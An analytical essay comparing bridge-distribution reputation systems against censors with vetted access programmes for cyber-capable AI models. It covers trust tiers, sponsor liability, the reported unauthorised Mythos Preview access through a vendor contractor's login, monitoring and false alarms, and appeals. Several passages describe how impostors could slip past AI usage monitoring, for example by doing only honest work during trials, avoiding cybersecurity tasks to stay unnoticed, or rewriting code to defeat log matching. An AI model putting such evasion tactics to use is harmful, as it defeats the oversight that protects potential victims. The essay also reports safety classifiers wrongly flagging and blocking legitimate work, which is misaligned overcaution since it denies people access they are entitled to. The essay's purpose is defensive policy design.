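Bridge distributors look at what a user has done inside the system, while the AI programmes mostly look at what an applicant did before joining. As far as their published rules show, the AI programmes require no period of good conduct before a user moves up a tier.

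| Step up | Evidence that counts | Minimum time as a member | Target for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| rBridge, eligible to invite others | Bridges still working | About 154 days | Automatic check |
| Salmon, level 6 | Server still working | 126 days | Automatic check |
| Lox, level 4 | Bridges still working | 128 days | Automatic check |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Professional record and security controls | None | Two weeks, currently longer |
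| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authority to test critical systems, and a need for more access | None | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Identity, trust, risk and intended use | None stated | None stated |

Some of Anthropic's evidence does depend on time, such as the year of registration it asks of small testing firms. A company's own red team can also support its application with a paid bug bounty programme (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. These periods are longer than a user needs to reach the top level in Salmon or Lox, but they are weaker evidence, because a company can exist for a year without doing anything, while a bridge that works for a year has served people all that time.

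An organisation can apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access straight away. If it qualifies only for Defense Access at first, it gets that while the review continues. A firm must be approved for internal work before it can apply to serve clients, but Anthropic sets no waiting time between the two.

OpenAI's scheme works in much the same way. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, existing members could ask for higher tiers if they did more to prove they were genuine defenders. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could improve cybersecurity more widely. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and Red organisations need separate approval for GPT‑6 Cyber.

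This makes sense for urgent work. A hospital under attack can't wait 126 days to earn trust, and an established testing firm already has a long record that the AI company should consider. But without a waiting period, AI companies can't filter out impatient applicants, which is the one advantage of waiting that the xz Utils attack does not undermine. Requiring thirty days of Defense Access before Red Team Access would be a small burden for most firms, provided that Anthropic could waive it in an emergency. It would give Anthropic some conduct to examine before it permitted exploit development.

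A record should also help honest users when something goes wrong. In an August 2026 post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user reported losing access after more than a month because of a fault that OpenAI had confirmed. When they verified again, OpenAI found them ineligible. This is the user's own account, but OpenAI warns on its troubleshooting page that reapplying doesn't guarantee restored access. According to a support reply in another thread, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, verification allowed neither retries nor appeals.

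Anthropic allows retries, but retries also help impostors, so OpenAI has some reason to be strict with strangers. It has much less reason to treat someone with a month of approved use as if they had never been a member. Salmon's users drop one level after a block and can regain it, which is more sensible because the block may not be their fault.

The more access a record brings, the more a thief will want the account. rBridge doesn't let users transfer credits to each other. OpenAI required individual Daybreak users to set up a physical security key by 1 September 2026. The key makes it hard for a thief to take over an account remotely, but it does little to stop a user from selling the account, because the user can mail the key to the buyer.

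### Evidence of good faith when misuse is silent

If an impostor blocks a bridge, the block can be detected, so a bridge that still works is evidence that its users are genuine. But misuse of an AI model may go unnoticed, so a clean account is evidence of good conduct only to the extent that the company would have noticed misuse.

Suppose one approved user in 1,000 is an impostor, and the company's monitoring would catch 30% of impostors within six months without ever flagging an honest user. Among the accounts still clean after six months, about 0.7 in 1,000 would belong to impostors. If monitoring would catch 90%, the figure falls to 0.1 in 1,000. If it would catch none, the figure stays at 1 in 1,000 however long the trial lasts. Even the best monitoring would catch none of the impostors who do only honest work during the trial period.

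So a programme needs evidence of something that an impostor would be reluctant to do. In cybersecurity, the best candidate is probably reporting flaws. Once a researcher tells a software maker about a flaw and the maker fixes it, an attacker can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. An impostor who reports a flaw therefore gives up a means of attack, much as a censor's agent gives up the chance to block a bridge. Public credit for the report would count for more than months of uneventful use, especially if the software maker confirmed that the flaw was serious and new.

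However, an impostor can report the flaws it doesn't need and keep the best ones. AI has made this easier. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, so somebody with a similar model could report dozens and still have plenty left.

The company could make this harder by comparing what an account found with what its owner reported. If the model identified a serious flaw in widely used software and the owner hadn't told the software's maker after, say, 90 days, a reviewer could ask why. An honest owner may have found that the flaw wasn't real, learned that somebody else had reported it first, or signed a client's contract that forbids disclosure. But an impostor would have to invent such explanations repeatedly, and some of them would be easy to check.

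This comparison works only if the company keeps the relevant records. Anthropic normally requires data retention in its cyber programme, but organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without having their data retained. Those organisations would have to supply the evidence themselves, and an impostor could leave out whatever it wanted to keep to itself.

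Biology has no good equivalent of a reported flaw. A researcher who publishes a protein design or a prediction about a virus can still misuse it afterwards, and publishing it may help others misuse it too. A record can show at most that an earlier project was real. The funder could confirm that the team did the work it had described, and the biosafety officer could confirm that the materials stayed where they should. That would be a fair reason to approve the team's next project faster, but not to raise its access permanently, because the next project may carry a different risk and the lab's staff may have changed.

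## Letting trusted users vouch for others

A newcomer has no record inside a system but may know someone who does. A dissident usually knows better than a distributor in another country which acquaintances might work for the police, and the distributor can use that knowledge by letting trusted users invite people. But a censor's agent who earns trust can invite more agents, who can then invite others. Proximax, rBridge, Salmon and Lox are all designed to prevent this, in different ways.

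### The invitation rules

In *Proximax*, by McCoy, Morales and Levchenko, the distributor gives proxy addresses only to registered users. They share the addresses with friends, who share them again, and none of these people have to register. Each registered user gets a personal web address that leads to a changing set of proxies, so the distributor can measure how much use each user attracts and how long the proxies last.

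A user can register someone else only if they and everyone in the branch of the invitation tree below them have good records. One suspicious member makes the whole branch suspicious, a rule that McCoy and colleagues compare to RICO, the US law against organised crime. An agent can therefore keep inviting other agents only while none of them gets a proxy blocked. But a user's score counts hours of use, so an agent can inflate it with dummy connections. McCoy and colleagues suggest giving less credit for users who look alike, such as those whose internet addresses are close together.

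rBridge relies on chance. The distributor works out how many new users its spare bridges can support, keeping about half the capacity in reserve, and sends that many invitation tickets to random users with enough credits. An agent who has patiently saved up credits may still not get one.

Suppose agents make up 5% of the eligible users and all stay quiet. They get about 5% of the tickets and use them all to invite more agents. If honest users also invite an agent by mistake one time in 20, nearly 10% of the newcomers will be agents. Because honest users sometimes invite agents but agents never invite honest users, the agents' share keeps rising, but slowly. If newcomers became eligible as easily as everyone else, agents would make up about 15% of users by the time the system had grown tenfold.

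rBridge doesn't penalize a user who invites a censor's agent. Wang and colleagues considered counting invitees' records towards the inviter's score, but thought the added complexity would make it harder to hide from the distributor which bridges each user has.

Salmon keeps each invitation tree on the same servers where possible. When a user needs a server, Salmon first looks for one that somebody else in the tree already has. If those are full, it looks for a server with room for the whole tree and reserves the places. A tree of ten or more gets a server that nobody has used. Ten agents on separate servers, each shared with nine honest users, could cut off 90 people. If one agent had invited the other nine and all ten shared a server, they would cut off only themselves.

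Douglas and colleagues simulated an attack in which everyone, agents included, had reached the top trust level and each agent had then invited one or two more. Without the grouping rule, the larger groups of agents cut off most users, in the worst case over 95%. Trust levels no longer helped because the agents had already reached the top one. Grouping reduced the damage, but an honest user who invites an agent is likely to keep sharing servers with that agent. The same applies to anyone who accepts an invitation code that a censor has posted in an online forum.

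In Lox, an invitee gets the same three bridges as the inviter and inherits the inviter's count of past blockages. A censor's agent therefore learns no new bridges by inviting other agents, and can't escape a bad record by inviting itself under another name. By the time it reaches level 4, an agent has had up to 12 invitations to give out. If it gives them all to other agents, the 13 agents know the same three bridges, whereas 13 agents in rBridge could know as many as 39.

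The Lox server keeps no invitation tree, and its operator never learns who invited whom. Inviters still have a reason to be careful, because if an invitee gets the bridges blocked, the inviter loses them too.

| System | Who can invite | What the newcomer gets | Who suffers if the newcomer is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximax | Registered users whose whole branch has a good record | A personal channel for sharing proxies | The inviter and the rest of the branch |
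| rBridge | Randomly chosen users with enough credits | Three random bridges | Whoever shares those bridges |
| Salmon | Users at the top level | A place on the inviter's server, if it has room | Mostly the inviter's own tree |
| Lox | Users at level 2 or above | The inviter's bridges and blockage count | The inviter and others with the same bridges |

### What the Proximax comparison tested

Proximax did badly in the only direct comparison, a simulation by Wang and colleagues, even though making a whole branch answer for one member sounds like a strong deterrent. Agents made up 5% of users and immediately blocked every bridge they were given. Proximax needed at least 2,400 bridges, while rBridge needed 108. In another test, 99% of Proximax users never had a working bridge, compared with 10% of rBridge users.

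Wang and colleagues blame Proximax's problems mainly on its shared records, which do permanent damage because the people in a channel stay together. In rBridge, users join a different group whenever they replace a bridge, so an honest user who was unlucky once will probably do better next time, while an agent's bridges keep getting blocked.

This gets worse as the tree grows. If 5% of people are agents, a tree of ten has a 60% chance of containing none. The chance falls to 8% for a tree of 50 and to under 1% for a tree of 100. Wang and colleagues tried limiting the trees to five steps, with five branches at each, which helped, but Proximax still did much worse than rBridge. A tree within those limits can hold nearly 4,000 people.

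Wang and colleagues' comparison left out invitations and kept the user base fixed, because McCoy and colleagues had not described their invitation process in enough detail to simulate. The result is therefore good evidence against giving everyone in a channel the same record, but little evidence about whether a distributor should hold inviters responsible for the people they invite. A distributor could stop a careless inviter from bringing in anyone else without cutting off the honest people already in the branch.

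### Organisations as sponsors

In AI access, an approved organisation is the closest equivalent to an inviter. The AI company vets the organisation, whose administrators then choose which employees and contractors may use the model. If the organisation offers a product built on the model, its clients may gain some access too. Kale (2026), in *The waitlist is not the control*, warns that a place in an access programme doesn't make an organisation ready to use the model safely.

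An impostor who invites other impostors adds less harm here than in bridge distribution, because one impostor with access to the model already has the whole capability. The greater danger is that an honest sponsor mistakenly lets one in. In the earlier calculation, a programme of 50 approved users, each with a 0.1% chance of being an impostor, had a 5% chance of including at least one. If those 50 are organisations and each gives access to 40 people, the programme has 2,000 users and the chance rises to about 86%.

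Still, there is a good case for letting organisations choose which staff get access. An employer has usually met its staff, checked their references and watched them work, and can dismiss or sue them. An AI company that expects hundreds of thousands of customers can't get to know their employees. If employers' knowledge reduced the chance for each person from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance for a group of 2,000 would fall from 86% to 18%. But employers would have to use what they know, and a busy administrator may add a whole department because that is quicker than choosing individuals.

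### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using the restricted model. The group reportedly gained access in early April, on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

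Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the company added that it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The statement doesn't confirm who used this route, for how long or for what.

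The rest comes from Bloomberg's reporting, as other outlets relayed it. One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used that person's login and guessed where to find the model. It kept using the model but avoided cybersecurity tasks, reportedly to avoid notice. SiliconANGLE writes that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

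Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the most notable misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The only case that involved a Mythos-class or Fable model was one of distillation. This fits the report that the group did nothing harmful, but Anthropic's paper covers only misuse that the company noticed and chose to publish.

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who was not surprised by the leak. He said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, so a leak was nearly inevitable. He also thought that China must already have gained access. The case provides no evidence of that, but it does suggest that a determined intelligence service could have done so with little trouble.

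### What sponsor liability would have changed

The reported route went through a supplier that Anthropic had hired, not through a Glasswing partner, so stricter vetting of the partners would have made no difference. Anthropic was effectively the supplier's sponsor, and the supplier was in turn the sponsor of its own staff. Any rules about sponsors would have to cover suppliers as well as customers.

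If the vendor had known that it would lose Anthropic's business if one of its people let outsiders use a model, it would have had a reason to supervise its contractors, but perhaps not a very strong one. Suppose the business was worth $5 million and better supervision would cut the yearly chance of a leak from 2% to 1%. If every leak came to light, the supervision would save the vendor an average of $50,000 a year. If only one leak in five did, it would save $10,000, which wouldn't pay for much supervision. In the Mythos case, outsiders had reportedly been using the model for about two weeks when a journalist's source revealed it.

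Liability could also encourage a sponsor to hide a leak. When a censor blocks a bridge, the distributor can in principle find out without being told. But an organisation may learn before the AI company does that an employee has shared a login, and if it would lose its access by reporting this, it may change the password and keep quiet. A sponsor that reports a leak promptly should therefore face a much smaller penalty than one that conceals it.

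Under Proximax's rule, Anthropic would have treated everyone at the vendor as suspect. That might be right for a day or two, while investigators work out which accounts are involved. A lasting penalty would be wasteful, because the vendor's honest staff were evaluating Anthropic's models and an AI company, unlike Proximax, can examine accounts individually. A more sensible response would be to close the accounts involved, stop the vendor from adding users and check its remaining users one by one.

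Lox's inheritance rule would probably have helped more than any penalty. In Lox, an invitee can't reach more bridges than the inviter has. By the same principle, a contractor's login should give access only to the models and tasks the job requires. If the group really had to guess where the model was, the login probably gave more access than that. Such a limit takes effect before anyone discovers a leak, so it would work even against someone who didn't fear being caught.

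Lox users also can't clear a blockage from their record by inviting a second identity of their own. Similarly, if one approved organisation removes someone for misuse, that person shouldn't be able to regain access through another. To enforce that, the AI company would need to know the names of individual users, not just their organisations.

### People without connections

People who know nobody inside a system that relies on vouching will find it harder to join. The bridge designers disagreed about how much of this difficulty to accept. McCoy and colleagues allowed registration only by invitation because they expected a censor to flood an open system with fictitious users. Wang and colleagues also required invitations, but hoped users would eventually invite friends they were less close to, so the system would spread well beyond small trusted circles.

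Douglas and colleagues objected that rBridge users can't know when or whether they will get a ticket, and that a newcomer can't join until a friend gets one. They wanted to serve everyone under censorship, so their system, Salmon, also admitted strangers with old Facebook accounts. Tulloch and Goldberg accepted that invite-only systems resist censors better but argued that they benefit only a fairly small group of well-connected people. Their system, Lox, therefore also admits strangers, who start with one bridge and have to wait for more.

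No real deployment has settled the dispute. Lox's compromise seems the fairest, because a lack of connections delays people without shutting them out. Lox can risk admitting strangers because the first bridge they get is worth little to a censor. An AI company can offer something similar only if its lowest tier of access is also worth little to an attacker.

Connections have had commercial value in getting access to AI models. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure, and Axios argued that they now also depend on AI companies for access to the best models. The AI companies sell this access, so they profit from some of their decisions about who can safely have it.

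Axios didn't show that the excluded firms were losing business, and it left open whether the approved ones would find flaws or build products that others couldn't match. Open models would limit any such advantage once they caught up, but a small testing firm can lose many clients in the months before then. Anthropic has since published criteria for its three cyber tiers, so applicants can work towards meeting them instead of only lobbying. Defense Access accepts individuals without a sponsor, much as Lox accepts strangers, but Red Team Access doesn't accept individuals, so a freelance tester has to join or set up a firm.

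### The White House list of trusted partners

The US government has added its own selection process, with rules that outsiders can't read. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit new models for government review before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British security think tank RUSI, explains that the government would see the covered models before any "trusted partner" did, and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers.

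There are conflicting accounts of the government's role. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress quotes OpenAI as saying that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could just mean that OpenAI told officials who the partners were. Quartz (2026) called the result "a state-curated access list", but it also quoted a White House official who said that companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cited a CNBC source who expected the White House to use Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software flaws, to approve which companies could use new models.

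The administration completed its framework in August but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details, and that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether they would include foreign governments. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said membership might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) listed basic questions that remained open, including which models the framework covered.

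Secrecy gives an advantage to companies that already have contacts in government. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that only big companies had read the rules, that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the framework published. Douglas and colleagues' objection to rBridge applies even more strongly here, because an rBridge user at least knows how to qualify for a ticket, even without knowing when it will come.

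The government could reply that published criteria would help impostors prepare. That may justify keeping the capability threshold classified, since the threshold could reveal what officials fear most, but it is a weak reason to hide how an organisation becomes a partner. Lox's rules and Anthropic's criteria are both public. A criterion that fails once impostors have read it was probably too easy to fake. If a rule requires a hospital or power company to confirm an applicant's work, an impostor who has read the rule still needs that confirmation.

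Published rules would also let organizations sponsor people who have no suitable employer. A university could vouch for a visiting scientist, an open-source foundation for a volunteer maintainer, and a body that accredits security testers for a freelancer. Each sponsor would start with a few places and get more as its nominees built good records. If a nominee misused the access, the sponsor would temporarily lose the right to add people. Its other nominees would keep their access unless their own accounts gave cause for concern. Applicants should have a choice of sponsors, because otherwise someone who had fallen out with the only sponsor in their field would have no one to vouch for them.

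## Detecting abuse and tracing it to a user

A sponsor can be held responsible for a nominee's misuse only if someone detects the misuse and traces it to the nominee. Bridge distributors struggle even to detect misuse, although the designs of rBridge and TorBricks assume they can.

### Confirming that a censor has blocked a bridge

When a user can't reach a bridge, the censor may have blocked it, or the volunteer who runs it may have switched it off. A reputation system should reduce its trust in users in the first case and only replace the bridge in the second. The obvious way to tell which happened is an active scan, which tries to connect to the bridge from inside the censored country.

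Vecna and Goldberg, in *Troll Patrol* (2026), explain why a distributor should scan as little as possible. If the censor identifies the scanning computer, it can watch that computer's connections and learn every bridge it tests. Volunteers who run scans may also face retaliation. Using a rented server avoids that risk, but the hosting company might cooperate with the censor. The censor might also filter business connections more lightly than home ones, so a successful scan wouldn't prove that ordinary users can get through.

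Tor can look for blocked bridges without scanning, by counting each bridge's users. Bridges report each day how many IP addresses connected from each country, rounded up to a multiple of eight, and a sudden fall could mean a block. In a 2011 study of Chinese censorship for the Tor Project, Karsten Loesing found this method promising, but he looked only at bridges that had received connections from about 100 or more Chinese addresses in a single day.

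Vecna and Goldberg tried the method on Belarus, which in February 2021 blocked bridges that Tor had handed out by email and that used obfs4, a disguise for Tor traffic. They identified 93 such bridges out of 1,890 and applied three rules to the daily counts. Loesing's rule, which flags a busy bridge when its count falls to 32 or below, detected none of the 93, even with lower thresholds. A rule that flags a drop from one day to the next detected five, but only at its most sensitive setting, which counted any fall as a block and also raised 995 false alarms.

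The blocked bridges had too few users for a drop in connections to be noticeable. Only 43 of the 93 had received any connections from Belarus in the months before the block, and none had recorded more than 24 in a day. Bridges in a reputation system will probably have just as few users. Tor's version of Lox gives each bridge to only ten people at first, and they may live in different countries. A censor could also hide a block by connecting to the bridge from its own addresses to keep the number of connections up.

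### Reports from bridge users

Users know when their bridge has stopped working, so Vecna and Goldberg rely on them to say which bridges need a scan. With the user's consent, the software sends a report naming the region and the bridge. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user received that bridge but doesn't reveal who they are. The distributor first tries to connect to the bridge from an uncensored country. If it can't, the bridge is offline and nobody loses trust. If it can, the distributor scans the bridge from the user's region, and if that connection also works, it counts the report as false.

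A censor could send false reports to force repeated scans until it spots the scanner. Each user's credential therefore carries a count of their false reports. The distributor never sees the count, but a user must prove the count is within a limit before sending another report. As with blockages in Lox, anyone the user invites inherits the count.

Users who exceed the limit lose the right to send reports but keep their bridges and their trust level. The penalty is light because honest people can easily send false reports. Their firewall may be unusually strict, or their internet provider may block more than others in the same country, as happens in India. Vecna and Goldberg also describe an extension that resets the count after a waiting period.

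Lox gives some users a reason not to report a blocked bridge. Users who are too new to get a replacement gain nothing by reporting the block, and doing so stops their own progress. If nobody reports it, they can keep advancing until they qualify for a replacement, but so can the agent who leaked the address. Agents are likely to be most common among newcomers, who have the least reason to report.

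Vecna and Goldberg built a prototype on Tor's Lox code, and each step of a report takes only a few milliseconds of computing. But they left the scanning to future work, and without it a distributor can't tell true reports from false ones.

### Watching approved AI users

An AI company can log what each account asked and what the model answered, run safeguard classifiers over the log, and have staff read whatever the classifiers flag. Anthropic requires data retention and human review by default in its Cyber Verification Program, although retention has drawbacks for honest users. Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't yet support human review of flags, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations already exempt from data retention. This means it admits the Bedrock customers it is least able to monitor. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations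 store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

Classifiers are less informative about a user once that user has been approved. OpenAI uses them to look for signs of suspicious cyber activity, but authorised and unauthorised tests can consist of the same requests. A classifier that flagged every exploit would routinely flag honest penetration testers. Classifiers already interfere with permitted work often enough that OpenAI's troubleshooting guide for Daybreak members covers unexpected safety messages.

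A mismatch between the requests and what the company knows about the user is a better signal. If a firm applied for access to test banks' security and then has the model map a water company's network, a reviewer should ask why, even though the same requests would be normal from another firm. To spot this, the reviewer needs to see the application and the account's history together. The method fails when the cover story fits the attack, for example when a front company claims the victim as its client. The reviewer would then have to check with the supposed client.

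Victims can also start an investigation. A hospital that finds an intruder may be able to give the AI company the attack code and IP addresses, which the company can search for in its logs. This resembles a user's report about a bridge, except that searching a log reveals nothing to the attacker. False reports are possible here too, for instance from a firm that wants a competitor suspended. Troll Patrol's approach would work well. A report would only trigger a check, and people who kept sending baseless reports would lose the right to send them but keep any access they have.

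The search fails if the company deletes its logs before the hospital notices the intrusion, for example if it keeps them for 30 days and the hospital takes 60 to find the intruder. Most victims also won't know whose model the attacker used, if any, so they would have to send their evidence to several companies, or to a public agency that passed it on.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a programme has 1,000 users, ten of whom are impostors, and its monitoring flags 90% of impostors and 2% of honest users. It will flag nine impostors and about 20 honest users, so only about 31% of the people it flags will be impostors. Most of the flags are false, despite the low error rate, because honest users outnumber impostors by 99 to one.

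How much a flag means therefore depends on how common impostors are. The table keeps the same 1,000 users and the same monitoring.

| Impostors among users | Impostors flagged | Honest users flagged | Chance that a flagged user is an impostor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| 1% | 9 | 20 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 20 | 4% |

The better a programme screens its applicants, the less weight it should give a single flag. If 0.1% of approved users are impostors, only about one flagged user in 23 is an impostor.

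False alarms also accumulate. If the monitoring wrongly flags a fresh 2% of honest users every month, it will flag more than 210 of the 990 at least once within a year. A programme that removed people after one flag would lose over a fifth of its honest users each year.

Human review can improve these figures a lot. If reviewers confirm 90% of the impostors among the 29 flagged users and wrongly confirm 5% of the honest ones, they will confirm eight impostors and one honest user. This assumes that the reviewers have information the classifier didn't. If they only reread the same conversation, they will tend to make the same mistakes as the classifier. They would learn more by calling the client whose network the user claims to be testing.

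### Suspicion after a block

After confirming a block, a bridge distributor must decide which user to blame. Salmon gives each user a suspicion score, equal to one minus the product of (n − 1)/n over the user's blocking events, where n is the size of the group at each event. In full groups of ten, the score reaches 34% at the fourth block, which is enough for a ban, while in groups of five it would reach 36% at the second.

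Douglas and colleagues treat the score as the probability that the user is an agent. But that probability also depends on how common agents are, which the formula leaves out. Suppose, for example, that agents block every server they receive and that Salmon then puts its users into new random groups of ten. If a fraction f of users are agents, an honest user loses a server with probability 1 − (1 − f)⁹, the chance that at least one of the other nine users in the group is an agent. Salmon bans the user after four such losses in a row.

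| Agents among users | Honest users banned | Share of banned users who are agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Under 0.01% | 99% |
| 5% | 2% | 74% |
| 10% | 14% | 44% |
| 20% | 56% | 31% |

A score of 34% is close to proof that a user is an agent when 1% of users are agents, but when 10% are agents, most of the people Salmon bans are honest. Salmon's trust levels and its grouping of friends would reduce the damage by keeping agents away from established users, so newcomers would suffer most of the wrongful bans.

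Errors in detecting blocks make this worse, because a user's score never goes down. In Salmon's small trial, unstable internet connections made the software report blocks that hadn't happened. The developers fixed that bug, but even one false alarm a year in a full group would get an honest user banned in the fourth year. Salmon could borrow the idea of a reset from Troll Patrol. If blocks stopped counting after, say, two years, occasional errors would no longer add up to a ban. Agents could use the reset too, but they would have to leave servers unblocked for long periods while other people used them.

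### From an account to a person

An AI company seldom has to suspect so many users. If the attack code from the hospital matches an answer in the logs, the company can see which account received it. Without an exact match, it might find that 20 accounts had worked on the same flaw and then compare their targets and timing. Salmon has no such records to distinguish ten people who hold the same address. An attacker can make matching harder by rewriting the code, perhaps with an open model.

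Finding the account may not reveal the culprit, though. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used an AI hacking framework called ARTEX to search the code-sharing site GitHub for the secrets that applications use to log in. With a stolen secret, the attackers could act inside an organisation as if they were its application. An approved tester who accidentally publishes an API key runs a similar risk, as does anyone whose login outsiders can use, which reportedly happened to a contractor in the Mythos Preview incident.

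The company should still close the account in such a case, because that stops the thief. But it shouldn't treat the owner as an impostor unless it has other evidence. A careless owner needs better security and perhaps a lower access limit for a while.

Short-lived credentials leave less opportunity for theft. For its two higher tiers, Anthropic goes beyond the seven-day limit on API keys and requires customers on its developer console to turn the keys off altogether. That seems right, because a stolen key could work for up to seven days, and the fastest successful attack in AISI's hardest test took only a little over five hours.

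Expiring keys don't help when several people willingly share one login, because the log then shows a single user. Anthropic requires Red Team organisations to use accounts on their own domain and devices they control, so an honest firm should be able to work out from its own records who used the model. But the AI company has to rely on the firm to finish the investigation, and a front company has an incentive to blame an invented employee.

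### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Microsoft has dealt with leaks from a vetted programme for much longer than the AI companies have. Its Active Protections Program gives security firms technical details of flaws in Microsoft's products before the monthly update that fixes them, so that the firms can prepare defences for their customers. A dishonest firm could use the details in an attack or pass them to somebody who would.

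In March 2012, two days after releasing a fix for a flaw, Microsoft found public code that could use the flaw to crash unpatched machines. Wee (2012), in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, wrote on Microsoft's behalf that the code's details appeared to match what the company had told its partners. The researcher who discovered the flaw had reported it through the Zero Day Initiative, a bug-buying scheme, which denied leaking it. According to SecurityWeek, the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response centre, which suggested that the leak came from Microsoft's partner programme.

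In May, *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) named the culprit as Hangzhou DPTech Technologies. Microsoft found that the firm had broken its non-disclosure agreement and removed it from the programme. The announcement said Microsoft had strengthened its controls but didn't explain how investigators had identified the partner. Markers that are the same in every copy can only show that a leak came from somewhere in the programme. To identify the partner, Microsoft would need to give each one a slightly different copy. An AI company gets something like this without extra effort, because a model's long answers usually differ from one user to the next, and the log shows who received which.

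The second case ended less clearly. In July 2025 hackers attacked many organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* (Satter, Reuters) reported that Microsoft had told partners about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. According to ProPublica, Microsoft first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, the day before it released a patch. Several security experts suspected that a partner had leaked the details. Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on the Chinese state, which denied any involvement.

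The timing suggests a leak, but attackers could have found the flaws independently, and Microsoft named no leaker. It wouldn't tell Reuters the status of its investigation. In its statement, it acknowledged that partners could abuse the information and said it removed partners that broke their contract, which forbids taking part in attacks.

Microsoft instead restricted all partners in countries where firms must report vulnerabilities to their governments, which would include China, a spokesman told Bloomberg (*Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws*, 2025). About a dozen Chinese firms were in the programme, according to Windows Central. They would no longer receive proof-of-concept code, which shows how an attack works.

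Microsoft has since added this to its published rules. Firms with a legal duty to disclose flaws are kept in the lowest tier and get general information six hours before the monthly update. Partners without such a duty can get details 24 hours ahead, and experienced partners can get them five days ahead. Members of a fourth, invitation-only tier help test Microsoft's guidance.

The restriction may be unfair to honest Chinese firms, since Microsoft has published no evidence against any particular one in the SharePoint case. But it addresses a danger that tracing can't. A firm that obeys its country's disclosure law hasn't deceived anybody, and expelling it afterwards wouldn't recall the information. AI companies should ask applicants whether they are subject to such a law, because a government could also order an approved firm to hand over flaws that a model had found.

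Microsoft also requires partners to report how they used the information. They must send feedback ten days after each update and, after 30 days, a list of the flaws they built protections for, with data on how those protections performed. Microsoft may suspend or expel partners that don't meet the programme's minimum requirements. Anthropic's published rules for cyber users don't require such regular reports. A quarterly list of completed tests would give reviewers something to compare with the logs. An honest firm would need a few hours to write it, but an impostor would have to make up tests and keep the story consistent.

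Microsoft's programme excludes firms that sell penetration-testing tools or exploit frameworks, so a partner has no legitimate reason to circulate working attack code. But an AI company's Red Team customers produce such code as part of their normal work, so finding it in a customer's possession is weak evidence of abuse.

### Suspending and reinstating users

An AI company investigating a user can narrow that user's access instead of withdrawing it, as Anthropic's rules allow. Restoring the safeguards that apply to the general public would stop the most dangerous work while letting the user keep using the model for everything else.

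Suspending a user because of a flag is reasonable if the review is quick. In the example with 29 flagged users, suspending all of them for two days would interrupt the nine impostors, but the 20 honest users would lose a total of 40 days of special access. Removing all 29 would make those 20 users lose their access permanently. The company should therefore suspend quickly and save permanent removal for cases that a person has reviewed. It also needs an emergency contact for suspended users, because an honest one might be in the middle of responding to an attack.

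Even careful reviewers will make mistakes, so people need a way to appeal. OpenAI accepts appeals against account deactivation through a link in its notification email or an online form. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the CVs of candidates for offensive-security jobs. According to the post, OpenAI rejected the appeal and refused to consider another. The recruiter had seen the same wording in other people's cases and concluded that no human had read the appeal. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this, but the error is plausible, since a professional hacker's CV is full of the words a classifier is meant to detect.

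Anthropic's cyber programme lets rejected applicants apply again, but its published rules don't set out an appeal for a member who loses access. Across all its services, Anthropic publishes how many appeals it processes and how many accounts it bans, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. For vetted programmes, it would help to know what share of appeals succeed. A high share would suggest that reviewers were removing people too readily, while a low one could mean either that the removals were justified or that the people hearing appeals repeated the first decision.

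A company also has to decide how much to tell the person appealing. The recruiter could have cleared up the matter in one sentence if OpenAI had said that the CVs were the problem. But an impostor who learns which request gave them away will word it differently next time. The company could avoid most of this problem by describing the concern in general terms and asking for outside evidence, such as confirmation of a test from the system's owner. An honest tester can usually get that within a day or two. Someone who didn't make the original decision should then judge the evidence.

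### Sharing information between companies

After one company removes an impostor, the impostor can apply to another. If three companies each catch 90% of impostors, and their checks are independent, an impostor who applies to all three has a 27% chance of getting into at least one. That chance would fall if the company that removed the impostor warned the others.

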